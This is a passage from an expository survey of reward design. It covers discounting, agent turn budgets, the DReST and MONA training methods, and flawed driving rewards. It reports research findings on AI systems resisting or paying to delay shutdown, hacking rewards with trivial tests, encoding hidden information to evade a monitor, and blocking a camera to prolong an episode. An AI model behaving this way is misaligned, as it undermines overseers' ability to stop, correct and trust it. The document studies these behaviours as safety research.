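These groups account for only part of the drop in performance. Discounting them alone lowered performance by about 4 points at each of the two larger sizes, compared with 10 and 13 points when every group was discounted. The comparison may understate the effect discounting can have, because ProCredit never discounts the score it uses to compare whole attempts.

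### Training on one total and scoring on another

AppWorld's tests count a task as complete regardless of how many turns it took, so an agent trained with γ = 0.95 is optimising something other than its test score. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the two can differ. In its example, an agent loses 1 point when it moves from state 1 to state 2. From there it can either lose another point and finish, or return to state 1 and gain γ points.

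With γ at 0.95, finishing is worth −1 − 0.95 = −1.95. A round trip is worth −1 + 0.95 × 0.95, or about −0.1, and looping forever totals −1, so the best policy under discounting never finishes. Without discounting, each round trip loses 0.05 points, so looping forever loses points without limit and is the worst policy, while finishing loses only 2.

Yin and colleagues point out that this happens however close γ is to 1. But the reward for going back in their environment equals γ, so changing γ also changes the environment. If that reward stays at 0.95 and γ rises to 0.99, looping is worth about −3 and finishing about −2, so the agent finishes. Raising γ therefore helps in a fixed environment, although no single value below 1 prevents the problem in every environment. A turn limit also limits the loss from looping. Over 100 turns, the loop loses 2.5 points, only slightly more than finishing.

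They also prove an upper limit on how much total return an agent can lose by training on the discounted one. Two of its three terms vanish as the agent's value estimates become accurate. The remaining term is

$$2\,L\,\sqrt{\xi}\,(1-\gamma)\,M$$

where L is the longest possible episode, M is the largest value the estimate can take, and ξ is a number, at least 1, that grows when the training data cover some behaviour poorly. More training can't reduce this term. For AppWorld's limit of 50 turns, with γ at 0.95 and M at 1, it is at least 5. A success rate can't fall by more than 1, so the theorem is no use for predicting the size of ProCredit's losses. It does explain why long episodes leave more room for them.

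Discounting is useful in other settings, where it can keep returns small enough for a value network to learn. When Yin and colleagues let simulated robots walk for up to 8,000 steps with γ = 0.999, the discounted returns often exceeded 1,000, and the networks had trouble learning values that large. ProCredit has no value network, its rewards are bounded and its episodes last at most 50 turns, so it doesn't need discounting for this purpose, and γ = 1 is the better default for agents trained this way.

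Yin and colleagues propose changing the value of the final state, which designers normally set to 0. In CartPole, where the agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole balanced, the two totals rank policies in the same order if the final state is worth less than 1/(1−γ), or 100 points at γ = 0.99. When the team set this value to 100.1, one algorithm learned to drop the pole within ten steps. Arctic-SWE's −1 is also a final value, applied only to invalid endings.

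### Giving a long search a fresh start

Limits on text length can also end an agent's run, and search agents reach them quickly because every web page they open adds to the text. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine that was sensitive to the exact wording of queries, so the agent often had to rephrase them many times. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, it gave a valid answer 99.9% of the time, and its accuracy on XBench, one of three test sets, was 59.8%. With 64,000 tokens, these figures fell to 67% and 22.8%.

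The smaller budget also changed what the model learned. Its runs kept hitting the limit during training. Its responses then became much shorter, which on its own might have looked like efficiency, but it also used its tools less and its reward fell almost to zero.

Nong and colleagues got more tool calls out of the larger budget by keeping only the five most recent tool results in full, along with all of the model's own reasoning. The agent then averaged 55 tool calls per question instead of 30, with less than half as much text in its context at the end. They also gave a bonus for each tool call, up to 30 calls, but multiplied it by the answer's score, so a long search that ended in a wrong answer received no bonus.

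In a further experiment, they reset a run once the model had written 32,768 tokens without answering. The software deleted everything except the instructions and the question, and the model started again. It could restart up to three times per run, and training used only the last attempt.

| Test questions | Without resets | With resets | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBench | 59.8% | 57.5% | −2.3 |
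| WebWalkerQA | 35.9% | 35.9% | 0.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 38.5% | 40.4% | +1.9 |

These differences are small and inconsistent, so they don't support resets as a way to improve accuracy. However, the model trained with resets wrote fewer extremely long responses, even when Nong and colleagues switched resets off for testing. This is probably because training mostly reinforced attempts that finished before the cut. The abandoned text earned neither reward nor penalty, so resets favour finishing within the limit without penalising every turn before it.

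### How many turns the test allows

Training without discounting gives an agent little incentive to finish quickly, and the effect appears when a test allows fewer turns than training did. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning at different turn limits, counting a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The next table shows the percentage-point gain from GRPO training for a 4-billion-parameter model.

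| Task | Full limit | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 70 turns | −1.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 10 turns | −4.8 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| BFCL (using software functions) | 24 turns | −0.5 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (querying databases) | 10 turns | 0.0 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +12.5 |

When limited to a quarter of the turns, the model did no better on any task after training than before. A model twice the size scored 42.8% on DeepCoder-MT at that limit before training and 31.5% after. The prompt stated both the total budget and the number of turns left, so the models had not simply misjudged how many turns they had.

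Zhu and colleagues traced this to what the models had learned. They compared the next actions of the original and trained models in the same situations. The trained model chose the better action in only 47% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 43% on FrozenLake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. Training had mainly taught the models to recover from errors, which uses up turns. The FrozenLake figures need some caution because the researchers measured action quality with a γ of 0.95, which penalises slow but safe moves, while the training objective did not. The DeepCoder-MT measure, the share of tests that the code passes, doesn't have this problem.

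Turn limits also complicate comparisons between published scores. FrogNano's developers reported 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified with up to 150 turns. Liu and colleagues measured 60.4% for the same model with 100 turns, although their setup differed in other ways, such as blocking internet access.

Zhu and colleagues propose BudgetMix, which varies the turn limit during training to prepare agents for tight limits. For each group of attempts at a task, it picks a random budget between 10% and 100% of the full budget and states it in the prompt. An attempt that doesn't finish within its budget scores 0. Compared with training on the full budget, BudgetMix raised success by 7.5 points on average when the test allowed a quarter of the turns, by 5.3 points at half, by 4.0 at three-quarters and by about 1 point with all the turns available.

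BudgetMix treats the turn limit as part of the task and shows the agent how many turns are left, as Pardo and colleagues did with their time-aware robots. Discounting penalises every extra turn on every task. With a visible budget that varies, the agent can learn to hurry when it has few turns and to keep checking its work when it has more.

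## Training agents to be indifferent to episode length or to look one step ahead

A coding agent usually can't change its turn budget, but a more capable agent might find a way, for example by requesting more time or interfering with whoever is about to switch it off. If longer runs bring more reward, ordinary training favours such behaviour. The DReST reward is meant to remove this incentive by training an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. A second method, MONA, deals with a wider class of unwanted plans by training an agent to consider only the reward for its next action.

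### Preferences only within a length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, want agents to satisfy a condition they call Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which shutdown comes at the same time.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories in which shutdown comes at different times.

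"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when it can have either, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks each. Given a free choice between a short run and a long one, a POST agent picks the length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses between short and long runs at random would not resist shutdown half the time, because agents in the real world rarely get to choose a length outright. Resisting shutdown only raises the chance of a long run, and it uses up effort that could have gone into the task. An agent that leaves the length to chance when it can choose freely has no reason to spend effort on better odds of one length, just as someone who has decided to toss a coin has no reason to pay for it to be biased. For the same reason, the agent wouldn't spend effort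 on bringing shutdown forward, whereas an agent that preferred short runs might misbehave on purpose to get switched off.

This unwillingness to make sacrifices is called neutrality. The argument assumes that capable agents avoid self-defeating sacrifices of this kind, and that resisting shutdown always requires the agent to sacrifice something. If resisting required no sacrifice, neutrality would not rule it out.

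### A reward that falls with repetition

DReST stands for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays a series of episodes in the same environment, without knowing which episode it is in or which lengths it chose before. In episode i of the series, collecting a coin of value c earns

$$r = \lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here N is the number of earlier episodes in the series with the same length as the one the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the maximum coin value the agent could collect in an episode of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1 and discounts reward for repeating a length, rather than for delay.

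Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times each length would have been chosen so far if the agent had chosen them all equally often, so the exponent measures how far the agent's use of the chosen length exceeds an equal share.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent plays perfectly but has chosen the long run every time so far. Its next run then earns:

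| Episode | Reward for another long run | Reward for a short run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.23 |

Four long runs in a row earn 3.70. Strict alternation would earn 4.11, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't observe its previous choice. Picking each length with probability one half earns 4.01 on average. Over 32 episodes, always choosing the long run earns 15.9, while choosing at random earns 32.7. Hiding the previous choice forces the agent to randomise, although hiding information from an agent usually harms learning, as it did with time limits.

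Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of two or more episodes, a policy with the highest expected return chooses all lengths equally often and plays each as well as possible. They measure these two properties separately. If L is the length of a run and C the value of the coins collected, discounted by γ as usual, the measures are

$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(L=l)\,\log_2 P(L=l)$$

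$$\text{usefulness} = \sum_{l} P(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid L=l]}{\text{highest possible } \mathbb{E}[C \mid L=l]}$$

With two lengths, neutrality is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one and 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time. An agent that picks one of them 21% of the time scores about 0.75. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those it could have collected in a run of the length it chose.

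### From one grid to unseen grids

The main grid in the 2024 experiments had coins worth 1, 2 and 3. An episode lasted four steps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. In the best short episode the agent collected the 2-point coin, and in the best long episode it collected the 3-point coin. Agents rewarded only for coins almost always pressed the button, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time.

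These agents stored their policies in tables and were each trained on only one grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with designs not used in training.

| Test | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST |
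|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, unseen grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, unseen grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

DReST agents were also more useful than ordinary agents on the unseen grids, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing lengths at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

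In a realistic task nobody would know m exactly, so Thornley and colleagues left it out of the formula in another grid and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. With λ at 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agents still chose the rarer length at least 11% of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough.

### Language models that still pay to delay shutdown

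Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on written choices between shutdown times. The August 2026 version of their post reported that two 8-billion-parameter models showed nearly perfect neutrality and about half their original tendency to give something up for a later shutdown. The team then found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their results. For the October 2026 update, they repeated the experiments with four other models, shuffled the options, and let the models reason before answering.

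Each training question described a task, such as analysing a dataset, and let the model choose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. A separate test measured whether models would accept lower scores to change the odds of an early shutdown. In one question, the model has to write a legal case brief, which scores 3 if shutdown comes early (a 65% chance) and 9 if it comes late (a 35% chance). The model can first write a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but this leaves less time for the brief and lowers the scores to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model would decline because the brief is worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

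The next table compares models trained with DReST to models trained on the task score alone. The last two columns give the share of answers in which the model paid for a later shutdown.

| Model | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Pays, ordinary reward | Pays, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% |
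| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% |

With only eight answers per question, a model that tossed a fair coin would score about 0.90 for neutrality, so gpt-oss-20b had learned to randomise almost perfectly. It still gave something up for a later shutdown in three quarters of its answers, although the biased-coin argument implies that such a model would almost never do so. Training on free choices moved all four models in the predicted direction, but most of the behaviour that DReST is meant to prevent remained.

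DReST might simply have made the models' answers more random, which would also pull a rate of 87% towards 50%. A second test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points, Qwen3-14B paid in 71% of answers after ordinary training but 45% after DReST, and randomness alone can't push a rate below 50%. The models also still changed the odds in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the work at one or both shutdown times and harmed it at neither.

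### Is neutrality worth its price?

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose a short run can collect 2 points and a long run 4. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 4, while a neutral agent that chooses the two lengths equally often averages 3. If the long run is worth 100 points, the neutral agent averages 51. As Thorstad says, the loss in points has no upper limit, although this neutral agent never loses more than half of what it could have collected. Both agents have a usefulness of 1, so that measure doesn't capture the loss.

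Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to an argument for not paying taxes: you will either go to jail or not, and either way you will be richer if you don't pay. This is a bad argument because not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, a neutral agent does its best for each possible episode length and ignores its own influence on which length occurs.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, and plan to test how much neutral agents achieve overall. Some loss is unavoidable, because the method is meant to make agents refuse to give anything up for a later shutdown. In the case-brief example, the neutral answer gives up 0.4 points. The loss would be smaller in practice if people decided how long the agent runs, since they could still give it more time whenever that was worthwhile.

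Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify this trade-off. One of Thornley's theorems implies that agents will try to prevent shutdown if they expect to do better by continuing. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, and that an agent that cares about human wishes would act on it. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Schlatter and colleagues found that three of thirteen leading models usually avoided shutdown to finish a set of mathematics problems. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate of avoidance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by giving clearer instructions.

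These points count against treating shutdown resistance as the normal case. They are weaker objections to using DReST as a failsafe, as Thornley and colleagues intend, because an agent whose goals have gone wrong may not care what people want.

In the discussion below the October post, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST alone would not stop an agent from creating other agents to carry on its work. The defender adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide them.

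### Leaving foresight to an overseer

DReST lets the agent plan as far ahead as its run lasts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that planning from the training objective. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return through a series of actions that the designer wouldn't want and may not recognise as a problem.

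Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected discounted return. MONA sets γ to 0, which leaves only the immediate reward, and adds an approval term. In state $s_i$, it favours the action a that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only those the overseer judges in advance to be useful.

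Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Careful tests score 0.9 and lead to a program that passes 60% of them, for a total reward of 1.5. Trivial tests score 0.8 and lead to a program that passes them all, for a total of 1.8. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is higher. MONA doesn't credit the first step with the reward from the second, so it favours the careful tests, which score 0.9 rather than 0.8 on the first step.

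Approval is an estimate of future value. As the racing-boat section showed, rewarding an agent with such an estimate at every step can keep it forever at an intermediate stage, short of the goal, if it maximises total reward over time. A one-step agent ignores later approval, so it moves on as soon as the overseer rates moving on more highly than staying.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the test-writing task, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a second model graded its tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write very simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the full problem. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality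 tests. The MONA agent had no incentive to write thorough tests either, because the grader ignored coverage. It presumably kept the better habits that the model already had.

In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this agent's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA agent did about as well as was possible without knowing the nationality, and the change had no effect on it.

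The model probably avoided mentioning nationality before training began, so the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. The evidence is a run in which the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still used the hidden signal.

The third setting was a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected the first box going in. An agent could keep the episode going by blocking the camera with one box and then push both in, which earned more reward overall if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to cheat this way, and one-step agents with accurate approval did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon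 to complete the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon let them do so without cheating.

### What the overseer may look at

MONA depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing its results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues instead gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the copy's score as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen copy picked up the signal. The agent was still optimising only one step, but the approval for that step now included the result of the next one.

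Predictions can also bring the problem back. If the overseer used a prediction market to estimate how well each summary would do, traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score without mentioning that the agent was cheating.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A designer has to make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and the agent still has an incentive to make each action look better than it is. Removing the training incentive to plan ahead also doesn't guarantee that the finished model won't do so. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that models trained on short-term rewards might still learn to pursue longer-term goals.

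An agent trained with MONA performs worse when it misses good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Because of this loss in performance, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

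### Choosing between the two

The two methods lead to different behaviour in the goal-or-stay example from the first section. With a limit of 20 steps and no discounting, walking to the goal earns 10 points in three steps and staying earns 20, so an ordinary agent stays. A DReST agent chooses each option half the time and averages 15 points. A MONA agent compares only the first step, where staying earns 1 point and walking earns 0, so it walks if the overseer's approval is more than 1 point higher for walking than for staying.

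DReST therefore can't prevent cheating that leaves the length of the run unchanged. Writing trivial tests takes two steps, just like writing careful ones, so a DReST agent would still prefer the trivial tests. MONA covers such cases, and it also removes the incentive to stay on for later reward, as the camera experiment showed. But it needs an overseer who can judge every step, whereas DReST needs only the length of each run and a rough estimate of the best possible score. MONA seems better when the main worry is a flawed reward and someone can review each step. DReST suits long tasks that no one can review step by step, provided that future versions reduce resistance to shutdown much further.

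The language-model tasks in both sets of experiments were much shorter than the 100-turn coding runs in the previous section. The DReST language models, which had at most about 20 billion parameters, answered one written question at a time, so none of them had a real shutdown to avoid. MONA's language-model episodes had two steps.

Extending DReST should be fairly easy in one respect, because group-relative training already samples many attempts at the same task. But a coding run can end after any number of turns, and the designer would have to estimate the best achievable score for each length, which is harder. For MONA, an overseer would have to rate every turn. Automatic checks like ProCredit's could supply the immediate reward, but they give no reward for a turn spent reading a file, so someone would have to judge whether reading it was a good idea before knowing whether it helped.

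## Eight checks applied to reward functions for self-driving cars

DReST and MONA change how an agent is trained. A designer can also test a reward function before any training by calculating the reward it would give for particular behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight checks of this kind and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars.

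They reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of these closely and usually wrote to the researchers for details the papers had left out.

| Check | What the designer asks |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of its results? |
| Preference order | When people agree that one drive is better than another, does it earn more? |
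| Indifference point | At what risk of a crash do driving and parking score the same? |
| Learnable loopholes | Does the reward pay for bad habits that trained agents show? |
| Missing terms | Do people care about an outcome that earns and loses nothing? |
| Redundant terms | Do two terms count the same outcome? |
| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward until an agent learned well? |
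| Incomplete specification | Does the paper state the reward, discount factor, ending rules and length of a time step? |

Failing any of the top four checks reveals a flaw in the reward. Failing any of the bottom four is only a warning.

### Crash or park

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared two outcomes. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The team could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. Six of the nine are shown here:

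| Main terms of the reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per metre | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Points for speed, −10 for a crash | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Points for matching a target speed, −1 for a crash | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Points for keeping clear of other cars, −50 for a crash | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| 1 point for crossing a junction, −10 for a crash | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
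| Penalties only, rising with speed for a crash | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The reward in the top row comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A car that crashes halfway along a 1-kilometre route earns 500 points for the distance and 3 for reaching 60 km/h. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane in the crash. If the crash completely wrecks the car, it loses only 0.00002 points for the damage, which it could earn back by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

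Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, but in most of these cases the gap is too large for their assumptions to matter. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where a crash is less serious.

### How many crashes are acceptable

Only two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk those two would tolerate. If a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, driving and parking score the same when

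$$G_{\text{park}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose success is worth 100 points, parking 0 and a crash −50. Then 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p is one third. Driving scores better than parking whenever more than one drive in three succeeds. To make this easier to judge, the paper converts p into a distance:

$$\text{distance per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)\times \text{route length}$$

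A car that completes one route for every two crashes, and drives half a route before each crash, covers an average of one route length per crash. To require 1,000 route lengths per crash, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 50 points to almost 100,000.

The junction reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 110 metres. The penalties-only reward belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and its limit is one crash every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which omits the effect of speed, but the final distance is correct.)

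For comparison, the team took the crash rate for American drivers aged 16 to 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much drunk driving raises the risk. LeTS-Drive's reward would still favour a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers, and none of the nine rewards was stricter. The comparison is rough because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, but under-reporting is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

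Recent reward functions can have similar limits. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching a goal. The penalty for a crash is a random amount between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 times the car's speed, so it can reach 4 points at a speed of 10. With that 4-point penalty, if each run has one goal and ends at a crash, and the smaller terms are ignored, driving scores higher than parking when more than 80% of drives succeed. That is equivalent to fewer than one crash every 4.5 route lengths.

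### When a large penalty keeps the car parked

Low crash penalties keep a car practising early in training. At that stage it crashes on most drives, so a realistic penalty would correctly teach it not to drive. It would then stop moving and, like the wolf that kept running into the boulder, get no more practice.

Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or treat the low penalty as temporary shaping. The true penalty should reflect the risk that people accept, but the designer can begin training with a smaller one and raise it as the car improves. If success is worth 100 points, a car that succeeds on 5% of drives should park once the penalty exceeds about 5 points, while one that succeeds on 99% should keep driving until the penalty reaches 9,900. This plan seems sensible, but the paper didn't test it.

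*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that did well with a small crash penalty. The agent earns up to 100 points for completing a route, and a crash ends the episode and loses 1 point. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues kept the penalty small so that, early in training, the agent wouldn't lose points for starting to drive. A car that crashes halfway through the route scores 49 and a parked car scores 0, so the reward fails the crash-or-park test.

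The resulting agent still hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an older and popular reinforcement learning agent, although it trained on 30 times as much data. A crash ends the episode and forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, so the agent earns more reward by avoiding crashes. The reward is a reasonable way to teach driving, but it can't be used to judge whether the car is safe enough to drive, because even a car certain to crash after a tenth of the route scores 9 points.

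*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) goes further and caps the crash penalty at half the reward earned so far or 20 points, whichever is less, so a crash can never turn a positive total negative.

### Paying for a style of driving

Of the 19 rewards, 13 clearly contained shaping, and another two arguably did. The shaping rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, steering straight or overtaking, or penalised it for changing lanes. These behaviours are often good, but a car may need to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy, as potential-based shaping does.

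In the racing game, agents failed to take the fastest line because the reward kept them near the centre of the track. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that a similar term, for staying near the centre line, was among the ten most common components in 200 rewards that a language model wrote for another racing game.

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them through tuning. Knox and colleagues suggest confirming a suspected loophole by comparing the returns of two runs, one with the bad behaviour and one with it removed but as little else changed as possible. If the run with the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward function is probably the cause.

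Jaeger and colleagues later found a loophole in Roach's reward, which the car receives at every step for driving at a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car gets the full amount. Some agents learned to wait through short green lights for the next long red one. Many eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights. CaRL's reward avoids the problem because a route is worth at most 100 points, however long the car waits.

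### Missing terms and double counting

If a reward has no term for comfort, a car can brake and swerve violently without losing reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine papers that leave comfort out. Terms can also overlap. A reward with both a crash penalty and a charge for repairs may penalise the same damage twice.

Abouelazm and colleagues found that most rewards add their terms together, so a large enough total from one term can outweigh another. They repeat an example from Knox's paper, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the car crashes into it because waiting loses more points. The speed-based reward in the earlier table subtracts 1 point for every second of waiting and 10 for a crash, so waiting more than ten seconds would lose more points than crashing.

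*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) proposes ranking the objectives by priority. Knox and colleagues suggest another approach, expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $10, it would take 1.16 million successful trips to balance one death. It is harder to find a price for comfort or for breaking a traffic law.

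### Tuning the reward until the agent learns

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched what it did, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This can produce a reward that works only with the algorithm and training time used for tuning. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward was tuned for only one of them.

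Knox and colleagues consider two kinds of adjustment legitimate. A designer can tune shaping that is kept separate from the true reward, or correct the true reward after an agent's behaviour reveals something the designer overlooked.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. It also tests how well a reward carries over from one training setup to another, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

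They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They then changed the discount factor (γ) or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward, the agent was fed for about 13,000 training steps when γ was 0.99 and about 94,000 when γ was 0.8. Agreement between rankings from different algorithms, tested on 107 rewards, ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

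The results for γ are less surprising than they look, because changing γ also changes the objective. Changing the learning rate doesn't, so the agreement of 0.11 there is better evidence that rewards can be overfitted to a training setup. Driving rewards can also be overfitted to the batch size, the amount of data used in each training update. With small batches, Roach's shaped reward gave a driving score of 34 and CaRL's simpler one gave 21. With batches four times as large, Roach's reward gave 2 and CaRL's gave 38.

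Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour each to train an agent on the grid. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong when the food and water were in opposite corners. Almost all added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn without it.

The most common cause of bad rewards was judging each state separately, and only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the states looks reasonable. Drinking earns about 0.3 points a step, whereas walking to the food risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, at −1 a step.

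The study also reports, less convincingly, that 68% of the participants it could assess had overfitted their rewards. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried earlier beat their final one with any of three standard algorithms by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, which is only 4 steps per episode.

Language models can now do this trial and error automatically. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 design choices for such systems and found that only four clearly helped. On two tasks for a humanoid robot, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. Like the crash-or-park test, this shows without any training that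 the benchmark's reward is flawed, and automated tuning towards that reward can't correct the flaw.

### A reward without its ending rules

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step duration. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details for the other nine from the researchers.

Without the ending rules, the return of a parked car can be impossible to calculate. LeTS-Drive's reward takes 1 point for every second of driving or waiting, so a parked car loses as many points as there are seconds in the time limit. Knox and colleagues used the paper's limit of 120 seconds. With the same reward and other limits, the result changes completely:

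| Time limit | Return for parking | What scores best |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | −30 | Parking, even compared with a successful drive |
| 120 seconds | −120 | Driving, if the car covers more than 1.02 km per crash |
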